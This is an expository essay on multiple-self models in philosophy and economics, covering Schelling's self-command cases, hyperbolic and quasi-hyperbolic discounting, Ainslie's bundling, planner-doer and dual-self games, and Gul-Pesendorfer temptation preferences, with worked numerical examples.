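# Multiple selves: models of a divided person and the question of whose preferences count

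## What it means to count a person's preferences, and how a person can be divided

A multiple-self model explains one human being's conduct by two or more selves with different preferences. Economists use such models to explain broken resolutions, psychologists to describe the gap between quick reactions and considered judgement, and therapists to give patients a way to talk about inner conflict. Philosophers have an older interest, since they want to know what makes someone one person. Much of ethics and most of welfare economics rests on the idea that it is good, other things equal, for people to get what they prefer. That idea requires saying what has the preferences. The usual answer is the whole human being, but it could also be the person at one time, or some part of the person. The term *preference-holder* means whatever has the preferences that count, whichever of these it is.

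### One person, one ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates one thing above another. "This is good" does not express a preference because it compares nothing, and even "this is better than that" expresses one only if it reports how a particular person ranks the two.

The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. She strictly prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. Her comparisons form a ranking if they are complete, meaning that X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that X ≽ Z whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z.

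A utility function represents the ranking with numbers, so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. The numbers once stood for amounts of pleasure, and people were assumed to prefer whatever pleased them more. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to start with the ranking and use the utility function to represent it. So a cigarette can have high utility, in the modern sense, for a smoker who doesn't enjoy it at all.

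In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, with no mention of mental states. On this view, called revealed preference, to prefer X to Y just is to choose X when Y is available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the prevailing view in economics and psychology is that preferences are mental evaluations. If so, choices are evidence of preferences, and in many cases good evidence.

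All of this leaves open who the agent is. In practice, economists assume that one human has one ranking of outcomes. The economist Thomas Schelling meant it as a criticism when he remarked in *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) that the consumer in economics textbooks "is a single person". Davis goes further in *Identity, Capabilities, and Changing Economics*, saying that economists made a person's individual identity *consist in* their utility function.

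### The smoker

At breakfast, a smoker gives her cigarettes to a friend and asks him to keep them from her that evening, whatever she says then. At nine that evening she demands one. She is sober, knows the medical facts as well as she did at breakfast, and means what she says both times. The friend has the cigarettes with him and wants to help her. Should he give her one?

The case simplifies one of Schelling's, in which a man grinds his cigarettes down the kitchen disposal and swears never again to risk orphaning his children. Three hours later he is out looking for a shop that is still open so he can buy more.

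The woman's ranking at breakfast is complete and transitive, and so is her ranking at nine. The standard example of disordered preferences is different. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. A dealer can trade her from A to C to B and back to A, leaving her thirty cents poorer with the stamp she started with. A smoker who destroys a packet every morning and buys another every night loses money in much the same way, but she doesn't hold a cyclic ranking at any one moment. Her problem is that the two rankings conflict, and completeness and transitivity apply only within each ranking. Her choices don't settle which ranking should count either, because she chose to give the packet away and is now choosing to have it back.

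Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, uses a hotel television to distinguish ordinary changes in taste, which are not a problem, from conflicts between a person's present and future preferences. Someone who expects to want the late film tonight normally makes sure that the room has a set. His present preference about tonight is the one he expects to have tonight, so he can act as a fair referee among his own moods. Another traveller also expects to want the film, but for that reason asks for a room without a television, and would even pay extra to have it disconnected. He wants now to defeat what he will want then. Schelling thinks that in such cases the person has no fair referee.

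Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, consider the obvious rules for deciding which self's preferences count and find them all arbitrary. Under a present rule the current self decides, so the friend hands over the cigarette when the woman wants it and confiscates the packet again at breakfast when she asks him to. Under a priority rule the earlier self decides. Economists would accept that rule only where the earlier self was the far-sighted one, so their criterion is far-sightedness rather than being earlier. A majority rule counts moments, so if the woman is against smoking at 51 moments out of a hundred, she should not smoke. But nobody has shown that moments deserve equal weight, and few economists would accept the result if most of the moments belonged to the craving. Giving extra weight to the rational self requires a way of telling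 which self that is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom they quote, concludes that the choice requires some outside standard of what makes the chooser's life better.

Practice is no more settled. American law, as Schelling described it in 1982, mostly favors the present self. A slimming resort has to let a guest leave when he asks, whatever he signed on arrival, and a promise to oneself has no legal force because the person who made it can always waive it. Friends tend to favor the earlier self. They feel bound to the sober person who made them promise, and whom they will have to face tomorrow.

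Schelling allows that someone who will not get up when the alarm rings is not fully himself: "It is not a different he, just an incomplete one." The same could be said of the woman at nine, but it fits a lucid woman asking for a cigarette less well than a half-asleep man. It could also be said of the selves who make the resolutions, since the man who sets the alarm is not in bed, and the woman at breakfast resolves to abstain at an hour when abstaining is easy for her.

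In Schelling's hardest example, from an old film of *Moby Dick*, three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while he pleads in clear language not to have the stump of his leg cauterised. Schelling first thought the sailors were obviously right, since Ahab would thank them afterwards. He later doubted that the thanks proved anything, and concluded that he knew no way to weigh an hour of extreme pain against a life and was, in effect, taking sides. So far, the friend seems to be taking sides too.

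### Four ways to divide her

Multiple-self models replace the one ranking with several and attach each to a different self. They draw the boundaries in quite different places.

- **By time.** A time-slice self is the person as she is at one moment, treated as having preferences of its own. Mitrouchev and Buonomo write a person as a set {s₁, …, sₙ} in which each sᵢ exists only at its own time tᵢ. The woman at breakfast and the woman at nine are two members of the set, and they never meet. Theories of discounting, that is, of how people trade later rewards against sooner ones, usually cut her here.
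- **By control over action.** Here the boundary runs between whatever makes plans and whatever moves the hand. The standard pair in economics is a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer".
- **By kind of evaluation.** One mind may assess the same cigarette in more than one way: by quick reaction or by reflection, by how strongly it pulls or by how much pleasure it gives, by how the evening felt or by how she remembers it. She can crave it at nine and judge it worthless at nine.
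- **By identity or consciousness.** On this division the selves are distinct identities or centres of awareness in one body. The clinical case is the alters that people with dissociative identity disorder report. Schelling offers a science-fiction version, in which several aliens lodge in one human body, some awake by day and others by night, each with access to only some of the memories. Nothing about the smoker suggests this. She remembers the promise perfectly well, which is why she is annoyed.

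### Literal and figurative selves

When people say things like "part of me wants a cigarette", others take it as a figure of speech. The central question of Jon Elster's *The Multiple Self* (1986), a collection of essays by philosophers, psychologists and economists, is whether the self is a unity or should be thought of as literally divided. On the figurative reading, talk of selves is shorthand for one person's conflicting wants, and a full description of those wants need not mention selves. On the literal reading, more than one thing does the wanting, so a description that mentioned only the person would be incomplete.

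Elster's collection also raises two separate, narrower questions. One is whether self-deception and weakness of will (acting against one's own better judgement) can be explained without a multiple self. The other is whether tools made for conflict between people, such as bargaining theory, also work for conflict within one person. If they do, that gives rather little support to the literal reading of the multiple self. In Schelling's example, a parent ties mittens on a child who scratches in its sleep, and an adult with hives can tie mittens on herself for the same reason. The technique works equally well in both cases, but nobody infers that the adult who scratches in her sleep is a second person.

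Schelling wavered on whether a person literally has two selves. In 1980 he disclaimed "anything mysterious or philosophically profound". In 1982 he still claimed only that people act *as if* they had two selves, but added that the more he thought about it, the less reason he saw to exclude the literal possibility. He was moved by the thought of a reversible lobotomy, or of body chemistry that switches a person's tastes and perceptions on and off. These are reasons to think that a brain could house alternating individuals, but weak evidence that a smoker's brain does.

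The psychologist Paul Bloom (2008), in *First Person Plural*, comes closer to the literal view, describing each of us as containing several selves with different desires, fighting for control. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, thinks the dispute conflates two notions of a self: a persona, which emerges from mental processes, and the substrate underneath those processes. A person may have many conflicting personas within a single substrate. This distinction is helpful but leaves the problem largely unsolved, because one still has to know whether the preference for a cigarette belongs to a persona or to the substrate.

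### Three tests for a supposed self

The three tests below are meant to distinguish a part of a person that has a stake in what happens from a mechanism that merely pushes behaviour one way. They are provisional tests drawn up for this report, not an established criterion, and other people might reasonably draw them up differently.

1. Lasting ends of its own. Does the supposed self aim at anything beyond the present occasion, and is the aim distinct from those of the rest of the person?
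2. Action adapted to secure those ends. If someone blocks the usual route, does it find another?
3. A frustration that matters morally. When it fails to get its way, is that bad *for it*, over and above any harm to the person?

The blink reflex, which shuts the eye when something flies at it, fails all three tests. It has a function, but it has no end that it pursues from one day to the next. If the eyelid is taped open, the reflex does not look for another way to cover the eye. If grit then scratches the cornea, the person suffers and the reflex does not. "The reflex wants the eye shut" is therefore a figure of speech. Scratching in one's sleep comes only slightly closer to passing, because it recurs every night but a pair of mittens is enough to stop it.

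A whole adult easily passes the test. The smoker wants to see her children grow up, she changes her plans when circumstances change, and thwarting her is bad for her even when it is justified. Ahab also passes, even as the sailors overrule him, so passing shows only that someone's preferences count for something, not that they should prevail.

The tests should not be tallied, because moral importance depends on the third, and the first two mostly help to identify whose frustration is in question. A company has lasting ends and pursues them cleverly, but few people think that frustrating those ends matters in itself. A newborn baby obviously matters, even though it fails the second test.

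The models are about the cases in between. The self that wants a cigarette at nine, for example, returns most evenings and is resourceful enough to find an open shop. But Schelling reports Elster's proposal that usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and arranges to constrain the other, which is absorbed in the current episode. Elster took this as a reason to regard the planning self as the authentic one. The craving certainly hurts the same woman who made the resolution, but it is much harder to say whether it also hurts some part of her.

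### Holder or process, and with what claim

For every self in a model, then, one has to ask whether it has preferences of its own or is only a process. A process has no claim on the friend, but it may be a clue to what the woman prefers, or an obstacle she would like him to help her overcome.

If a self within a person holds preferences of its own, the question is what claim it has, and finding out which self is the "real" one may not answer that. Schelling imagines a patient who begs for death every night and is relieved every noon that nobody listened. He argues that both selves can be authentic, like conjoined twins who must live or die together but do not share pain. The problem is then "distributive, not one of identification", a matter of how to deal fairly with two parties who need opposite things. Most economists doubt that anyone can compare one person's satisfaction with another's,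 and Schelling met the same difficulty in comparing the selves of one person.

Answers to these questions may not carry over from one model to another, because the models divide a person in different ways. Economists often treat the far-sighted planner, the cool state of mind and the reflective system as roughly the same self. But Mitrouchev and Buonomo point out that planner and doer may both be present at any moment, one wanting the cake and the other holding back, whereas temporal selves exist strictly one after another. Dividing a person by control can therefore split a single temporal self. The kinds of evaluation do not match the other divisions either. The woman at nine o'clock may reason carefully about which shops are open, and her resolution at breakfast may have been a reflex of guilt.

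Schelling gives an example from his boyhood in which either of two selves could be called the planner. Inspired by a film about an Antarctic expedition, he resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. Each night a warm boy took the blanket off the bed, and some hours later a cold boy woke, cursed him, and resolved to put it back the next evening. By bedtime the warm boy was in charge again. The warm boy had the long-range project, but he was also the one carried away by a daydream, and the cold boy made plans too, so anyone who sides with the planner must first decide which boy that is.

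## Selves at different times: discounting and bargaining

Schelling's boy throws off a blanket at bedtime and curses himself for it a few hours later. His tastes need not have changed in between. If he gives extra weight to rewards available now, he will rank the same two options differently as a reward comes near, and his plans will reverse. This tendency, called present bias, is the main reason economists have had for splitting a person into time-slice selves.

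### Three discount curves

To discount a reward is to value it less because it comes later. Paul Samuelson set out the standard economic model in 1937, a year before he proposed defining preference by choice. In that model a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D has the present value

V = A × δ^D

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9 per day, each extra day of waiting removes a tenth of whatever value is left.

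Suppose a woman can have either 60 units on day 10 or 100 units on day 12, and she discounts exponentially, by a factor of δ per day. The larger reward always comes two days after the smaller one, so on any day up to day 10 it is worth (100/60) × δ² times as much to her. Because this ratio doesn't depend on the current date, even an extremely impatient exponential discounter never reverses a plan unless she learns something new.

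The economist Robert Strotz pointed out in 1956 that any other curve makes preferences inconsistent over time. He didn't say which curve people actually have. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed one in the 1970s, and Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, traces it to experiments by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein. Herrnstein's subjects divided their responses between two sources of reward in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate the rewards were. Applied to a single choice, this makes value fall in inverse proportion to delay. The usual formula for this hyperbolic discounting is

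V = A/(1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, the two rewards have these values:

| Day | 60 units on day 10 | 100 units on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 30 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 33 |

On day 0 she prefers the hundred. On day 8, two days before the earlier reward, she values the two equally, and after that she prefers the sixty. Her preference changes, although k and the rewards do not, because the extra two-day wait for the hundred matters more as the rewards get closer. It raises the divisor only from 11 to 13 when the sixty is ten days away, but triples it from 1 to 3 when the sixty is available immediately.

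Most economists use a third curve, which is easier to handle mathematically. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to model transfers between generations, and David Laibson applied it to individuals in the 1990s. In this quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta form, an immediate reward keeps its full value and every later one is worth

V = A × β × δ^D

with β between 0 and 1. So β is a one-off penalty for not being available now, and the rest is ordinary exponential discounting. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 per day, the hundred wins on day 0 by 44 to 27 and still wins comfortably on day 9. On day 10 the penalty no longer applies to the sixty, which wins by 60 to 49.

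The two curves therefore make different predictions when both rewards are delayed. Ainslie reports that people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often no longer preferred it when both payments were delayed by another three years. Neither reward was immediate in either choice, so β can't explain the switch.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

A naive agent expects her present preferences to last, while a sophisticated agent foresees that they will reverse. In the example, both prefer the hundred on day 0. The naive agent plans to wait for it but then takes the sixty.

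The sophisticated woman knows on day 0 that this plan will fail. She would give up as much as 2.2 units that day (7.7 minus 5.5) for a commitment device that removed the sixty. Without one, she can only choose among plans that each later self will carry out when its turn comes, given what the others will do. Game theorists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium. Here the only such plan is to take the sixty, so she can foresee the failure but not prevent it. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who analysed both types from 1999 onwards, gave the sophisticated agent no way to strengthen her motivation once the temptation had arrived.

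### Ainslie's bargain

Ainslie thinks people can do better than this without outside help, and he explains how with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they expect to meet again, they may cooperate, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

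Every Saturday, a man is tempted to get drunk. Each time, he would most like to drink that night and stay sober on all the other Saturdays, but he would rather stay sober every week than get drunk every week. If his choice on one Saturday had no effect on the others, he would get drunk every week, even though he likes that outcome less than always staying sober.

His choices on different Saturdays affect one another because he is unsure what he will do next week, and tonight's choice is evidence about it. If he drinks tonight, he has less reason to expect to be sober next Saturday. When that day comes, he remembers the lapse, and abstaining seems less worthwhile because he expects to lapse again anyway. So his whole expectation of staying sober is at stake each time he decides whether to drink. A personal rule such as "I don't drink on Saturdays" defines which choices he treats as test cases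 for one another.

Treating choices as a group is called bundling, and it can change which reward looks better. On day 9 of the example, the woman prefers the sixty by 30 to 25. Now suppose that she faces five such choices, ten days apart, and takes the present one to settle them all:

- Earlier rewards: 60/2 + 60/12 + 60/22 + 60/32 + 60/42 ≈ 41.0
- Later rewards: 100/4 + 100/14 + 100/24 + 100/34 + 100/44 ≈ 41.5

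The larger rewards together are now worth slightly more than the smaller ones. The sixty is still worth more in the nearest pair, but the hundred is worth more in the other four, and a bundle of only four choices would not have been enough to reverse the preference. With exponential discounting, no bundle could reverse it, because the same reward would be worth more in every pair, by the same proportion.

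Whether this works at the moment of temptation depends heavily on k. On day 10, when the sixty is available immediately, the earlier rewards are still worth much more to her over five choices, 71.7 against 50.7. To resist, she would have to believe that nearly a thousand choices, spread over about 27 years, depended on this one. If k is 0.5 instead of 1, five choices are enough. Ainslie wants to explain how people resist immediate temptations, and his mechanism can do that much more easily for moderately impatient people than for very impatient ones.

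People can also reinterpret their personal rules. The drinker may decide that New Year's Eve doesn't count, and then that his birthday doesn't. A clear line between some and none makes such exceptions harder to excuse. Ainslie uses this to explain why most smokers eventually quit for good, and about half of alcoholics do, while only about five percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Dieters have to eat something, so they have no equally clear line. The figures fit his account, but food also differs from tobacco in other ways, most obviously in that going without it causes hunger.

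Ainslie's example of Orthodox Jewish smokers is more telling. They may smoke all week but never on the Sabbath, and they report that abstaining then takes little effort, though it should be a strain if willpower works like a muscle. Ainslie argues that choices are tiring when they are close, and that this one isn't close for these smokers.

### Evidence from animals

Pigeons also reverse their preferences. In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) let pigeons choose between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second delay. The birds always took the smaller reward. The experimenters then added an earlier choice, in which a bird could either keep both options or restrict itself to the larger reward. When the delay between this choice and the food options was short, the birds kept both options and then took the smaller reward,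 but when the delay was longer, they restricted themselves to the larger one.

In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave birds a small amount of food at once if they pecked a key and a larger amount later if they refrained. Most pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. He then let them peck a differently colored key beforehand, which removed the chance to take the small reward. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked this key, but left it alone when it had no such effect. So at least a few pigeons will act purely to block a later choice of their own.

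These results make it harder to infer several selves from precommitment. A bird that restricts its own options behaves rather like the smoker who gives away her cigarettes, but few people would conclude that the bird has more than one self.

### Present bias in people

Someone may prefer money today because she doubts the later payment will arrive, or because collecting it is a nuisance. Economists also have to allow for the possibility that a second hundred dollars is worth less to her than the first. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger devised a method for estimating both discounting and the declining value of extra money by asking people to divide a sum between an earlier and a later date.

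Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this method. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely across studies. The type of reward, money or something else, accounted for more of the variation than any other factor they examined. They also found modest selective reporting that exaggerated present bias, and correcting for this reporting weakened the difference between types of reward.

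Economists still dispute the results for money. *How Soon is Now?* explains that researchers in several experiments found little or no present bias once they had made early and late payments equally convenient to collect. To do that, however, they often delayed even the earliest payment slightly, which may have removed the immediacy they were trying to study. Imai and colleagues did find that the delay before the supposedly current payment affected the estimates in studies of money. Present bias looks like a real tendency on average, but the smoker's friend can learn very little from the average about how strong the smoker's own bias is.

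### Experiments on bundling

Ainslie describes an experiment by the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001). They first used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each student preferred to a larger later one. The students then faced five such choices, spaced several days apart. Some made each choice separately. Others made one choice at the start that fixed all five, and a much larger proportion of them chose the later payments. A third group chose separately, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose each time. The proportion of this group that chose the later payments fell between those of the other two. The pattern was the same when the students chose between amounts of pizza instead of money.

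The third group matters most for Ainslie's theory, because when one choice fixes all five, the experimenters bind the participant, whereas a person following a rule can still break it next week. The suggestion alone also had a weaker effect, which Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, note was statistically significant for food but not for money. A later experiment by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues offered students four choices two weeks apart. Smokers became more patient when a single choice fixed all four, and also when the experimenters merely suggested that the first predicted the rest. Non-smokers did not, perhaps because they were already controlling their impulses. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* counts four bundling experiments, three with positive results, which is not many for a general theory of willpower.

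There is better evidence that people add up delayed rewards roughly as the theory requires. Stein and Madden asked 252 American adults about hypothetical payments totalling $500 or $1,000, with the larger total starting later. They split each total into one, three or nine instalments, so that bundling would not also increase the total. The average delay people would accept before the larger payment rose from 266 days for a single payment to 443 days for three instalments and 715 for nine. The hyperbolic formula predicted the averages fairly well, but individual responses varied too much for the researchers to confirm a match. Rats also became more patient when one choice fixed their next three servings of sugar water, so adding up rewards evidently doesn't require human-like self-understanding.

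None of this shows that the underlying curve is a pure hyperbola, because bundling can also help a beta-delta discounter. The one described earlier, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, would resist the sixty on day 10 if she bundled just two choices, since the later rewards would be worth 93 to her and the sooner ones 87. Ainslie replies that this model assumes patience about distant rewards, which itself needs explaining. He compares two steep curves, one exponential and one hyperbolic, that both give a value of 1 to a reward of 10 units arriving in ten days. A series of ten such rewards, ten days apart, is worth 1.11 on the exponential curve and 3.08 on the hyperbolic one. So if people start out steeply impatient, they gain much from bundling only if their curve is hyperbolic. Bundling may well be how children learn patience, but most of the human evidence above comes from students and other adults,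 who could already have learned it.

### Can selves who never meet bargain?

The drinker on Friday can't make his Saturday self an offer and hear the answer. If he breaks the rule on Friday, his Saturday self can't punish him, because Friday is over. The threat of punishment that usually sustains cooperation in a repeated game therefore seems to be missing.

Ainslie agrees that later selves do not retaliate, but he argues that the prospect of losing confidence in oneself deters a person much as the prospect of retaliation does between people. A recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because he fears that it would destroy his present confidence that he will stay sober, and without that confidence he has little reason not to get drunk tonight.

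This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves very little bargaining, since nobody makes an offer or accepts one. The person simply predicts his own behavior and knows that the prediction depends partly on what he does now. The threat also works only because tonight's drinker already cares about his later sobriety, though he discounts it, whereas in the standard prisoner's dilemma neither prisoner has to care how long the other spends in jail.

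In a thought experiment that Ainslie credits to his colleague John Monterosso, an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. Refusing tonight's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, tonight's cigarette seems harmless. Ainslie concludes that her choice matters to her as a precedent. But either prediction rules out every effect of tonight's cigarette on her later smoking, including effects through habit or nicotine cravings. The example shows that she cares about those later effects, but not that they work through her predictions about herself.

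Ainslie acknowledges that direct evidence for his model is hard to obtain, and says the best argument for it may be that it is simpler than the alternatives. People rarely report treating their choices as test cases, and Ainslie (2012), in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, grants that "we experience ourselves as basically unitary".

### Bratman's single planner

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains resolutions without dividing the person. On his view, an intention differs from a desire because it settles what to do. Once a woman has decided not to smoke tonight, she can build other plans around that decision, and she needs a good reason to reopen it. This stability is useful because nobody has time to reconsider everything, and people often have to coordinate what they do today with what they will do next month. If she craves a cigarette at nine, the craving need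 not count as a reason to reconsider, since she expected it when she made the plan.

Bratman doesn't think people should stick to every plan. For him it matters whether the person would later be glad to have held firm and would regret having given in. That is plausible for the smoker, but it relies on the sort of retrospective approval that Schelling came to distrust in Ahab's case.

Ainslie objects that refusing to reconsider can't explain how people reconsider in the middle of temptation and still hold firm. William James described effortful will as keeping both alternatives steadily in view, including the one being given up. Bratman could partly answer this, because the smoker can think vividly about a cigarette without reopening the question of whether to have one. But sometimes she does reopen it, and then she may keep to the plan because she thinks one lapse will make the next more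 likely. A single planner can think this way, so once Ainslie gives up retaliation, his mechanism is compatible with Bratman's picture of one agent whose plans extend over time.

### The time-slice self and the three tests

A time-slice self has trouble passing the first test, which requires a self to have lasting ends of its own. At nine the woman wants a cigarette, and she also wants to see her children grow up. She already had the wish about her children at breakfast, so it does not belong only to her nine o'clock self. Her wish for a cigarette right now is more distinctive of that hour, but it concerns only that occasion.

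The second test requires action adapted to secure those ends. If the nearest shop is closed and she walks to another, the trip may take half an hour, and a self that exists only at nine can't make it. Something that persists does the adapting, either the woman or perhaps a craving that returns every evening. Ainslie often has the recurring craving in mind, since he describes the bargainers as reward-seeking processes that share some goals and not others. Such a process might do better on the tests, but it would be a subagent, a part of the mind with goals and some means of pursuing them.

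An hour of unsatisfied craving is bad for the woman while it lasts. The third test is whether it harms a nine o'clock self in addition to harming her. Nothing in the theory of discounting suggests that it does, and counting both harms would count the same hour twice. Someone who thinks that the woman tomorrow may not be fully the same person will disagree, but they would need a theory of personal identity to support their objection, because the discount curve doesn't support it.

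In the worked example, the same formula and value of k produce both the preference for the hundred and the later preference for the sixty. So preferences can reverse even if only one self holds them. The smoker's two requests can both be hers, and since the same k can produce both, the curve gives her friend no reason to favor either.

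## Planner and doer

A chain of time-slice selves has nobody in charge of it. The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin thought that this picture left out self-control, because a person who controls herself is both the one controlling and the one being controlled. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), they therefore described a person as a far-sighted planner, present throughout, and a succession of short-sighted doers. On this view, the smoker at nine o'clock disagrees with herself at that moment as well as with her breakfast self.

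### Willpower and rules

Shefrin and Thaler (1978) set out the mathematics in an earlier draft with the same title. Each period t has its own doer, which chooses its consumption, cₜ, and gets satisfaction Zₜ(cₜ), which always rises with consumption. A doer cares only about its own period. The planner consumes nothing and ranks whole lives by a function V(Z₁, …, Z_T) of the doers' satisfactions. Without any control, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend it all.

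The planner can prevent this through willpower, which the model represents with a parameter θ that works like guilt. Raising θ lowers both the doer's total satisfaction and the satisfaction it gets from each extra unit of spending, so the doer stops spending sooner. The planner can instead impose a rule that restricts the doer's options, such as an annuity or a ban on borrowing.

Suppose a woman has 200 to spend over two days, each doer's satisfaction from spending c is √c − θc, and the planner adds the two satisfactions.

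| | Day 1 spending | Day 2 spending | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 200 | 0 | 14.1 + 0 = 14.1 |
| Best use of willpower | 40 | 160 | 3.2 + 12.6 = 15.8 |
| Rule of 100 a day | 100 | 100 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Willpower is barely better than no control, because guilt takes away half the pleasure of spending on the first day. The planner therefore cuts that day's spending to 40, far below the 100 that would be best without guilt.

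Real rules are less attractive than this one, because they cost money to enforce and can't anticipate every legitimate exception. Still, they explain some behavior that is puzzling under standard theory, in which removing an option can never help a consumer. Savers used Christmas clubs that paid no interest. Other people borrowed against their savings accounts at a higher rate than the accounts paid, which makes sense if they had a rule against drawing down savings.

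Like a time-slice self, the doer does badly on the three tests because it lasts for one period and wants only satisfaction within that period. The planner has lasting ends, but it has no satisfactions apart from the doers', so when its plan fails, the only loss is that the woman gets less on some day than she could have had.

### A game with a cost of self-control

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine turned the idea into a more general game. In the model of Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, a patient long-run self plays against a sequence of short-run selves, one per period. They all have the same preferences about the current period, but only the long-run self cares about later ones. In each period the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self prefers, at some cost to both. The short-run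 self then takes whichever action it now likes best. In the simplest version the cost is proportional to the immediate satisfaction she gives up:

cost = γ × (immediate utility of the most tempting option − immediate utility of the chosen option)

For the woman who could have 60 units on day 10 or 100 on day 12, resisting the 60 on day 10 takes self-control, which lowers her payoff by 60γ. Ignoring ordinary discounting, waiting is therefore worth 100 − 60γ to her. She waits if γ is less than two-thirds and takes the 60 if it is more. On day 0 neither reward is available, so she has no temptation to overcome and can commit to the 100 with almost no loss. Her preferences reverse, as they do with present bias, but the long-run self's valuation of the two rewards never changes.

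The long-run self can predict exactly how each short-run self will respond. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game therefore has the same solutions as a decision problem for one agent, who maximizes long-run utility minus the cost of self-control. They accept that the model could equally well describe a single self whose behavior results from two interacting subsystems.

A more practical difficulty is deciding how long a short-run self lasts. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that if this self cares only about the current period, the model's predictions depend too much on exactly when decisions occur. Even adding periods in which nobody acts can change the predictions. They solved this by letting the short-run self look some way ahead, which is probably more realistic but makes it a little more like a planner.

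### One person choosing between menus

In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer model temptation without a second self. They ask how a person ranks *menus*, the sets of options from which she will choose later. In standard theory a menu is as good as its best item, but a person who faces temptation may strictly prefer a smaller menu.

They assume that her ranking of menus is complete and transitive and satisfies versions of the usual axioms of choice under risk. They add an axiom called Set Betweenness: if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. From these assumptions they derive a formula for the value of any menu:

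U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y can each be any item on the menu, u measures how good an item would be if she had committed herself to it, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose that for the smoker, abstaining has u = 10 and v = 0, while smoking has u = 4 and v = 5.

- With no cigarettes in the house, the evening is worth 10 + 0 − 0 = 10.
- With cigarettes in the house, she abstains, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 5. But resisting costs her 5, so the evening is worth 10 − 5 = 5.
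- If she had no option except to smoke, it would be worth 4 + 5 − 5 = 4.

She would therefore give up to 5 units to get rid of the cigarettes, even though she wouldn't have smoked them. If v for smoking were 8, she would smoke, and having the choice would be worth no more to her than having to smoke.

None of these numbers changes between breakfast and nine o'clock. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that removing a temptation makes her unambiguously better off, whereas in Strotz's model it helps one self and harms another. Their conclusion would be convenient for her friend, but it depends on treating the craving only as a cost. When she smokes, the two v terms cancel and leave u, so satisfying the craving adds nothing to her utility. Someone who thinks satisfying the craving should count could accept the formula as a description of her choices and still deny that it measures her welfare.

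Set Betweenness is also open to doubt. Gul and Pesendorfer note that temptations may accumulate, making a combined menu worse than either of the two menus in it. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2005) that the axiom excludes plausible kinds of temptation, and they propose weaker axioms.

### Telling the models apart

Seeing someone pay to remove an option she would have refused anyway would help distinguish the models. A sophisticated beta-delta discounter has no reason to do that, because a temptation harms her only if she gives in. In both the dual-self model and the menu model, resisting is itself unpleasant, so a person would pay to avoid having to resist.

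Adding an option that the diner doesn't choose could distinguish those two models. Suppose that a salad, a burger and a sundae have long-run values of 10, 7 and 0 and immediate attractions of 0, 1 and 3, and that the cost of self-control is the *square* of the attraction she gives up. Offered only the salad or the burger, she orders the salad, by 9 to 7. If the sundae is also available, the salad is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and the burger 7 − 4 = 3, so she orders the burger as a compromise. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner could never switch like this, because she compares u + v for each dish whatever else is on the menu.

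Fudenberg and Levine proposed rising costs of this kind because of experiments on mental load. In one by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999), people trying to remember a long number chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often than people remembering a short one. This suggests that resisting temptation uses some limited mental capacity, but it doesn't show that the capacity belongs to a separate self.

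The dual-self model satisfies all of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms when it uses the simpler, proportional cost of self-control. In that case, no record of choices could show whether one self or two had made them. Fudenberg and Levine hoped that introspection and evidence from the brain would help settle the question.

### One valuation system or two?

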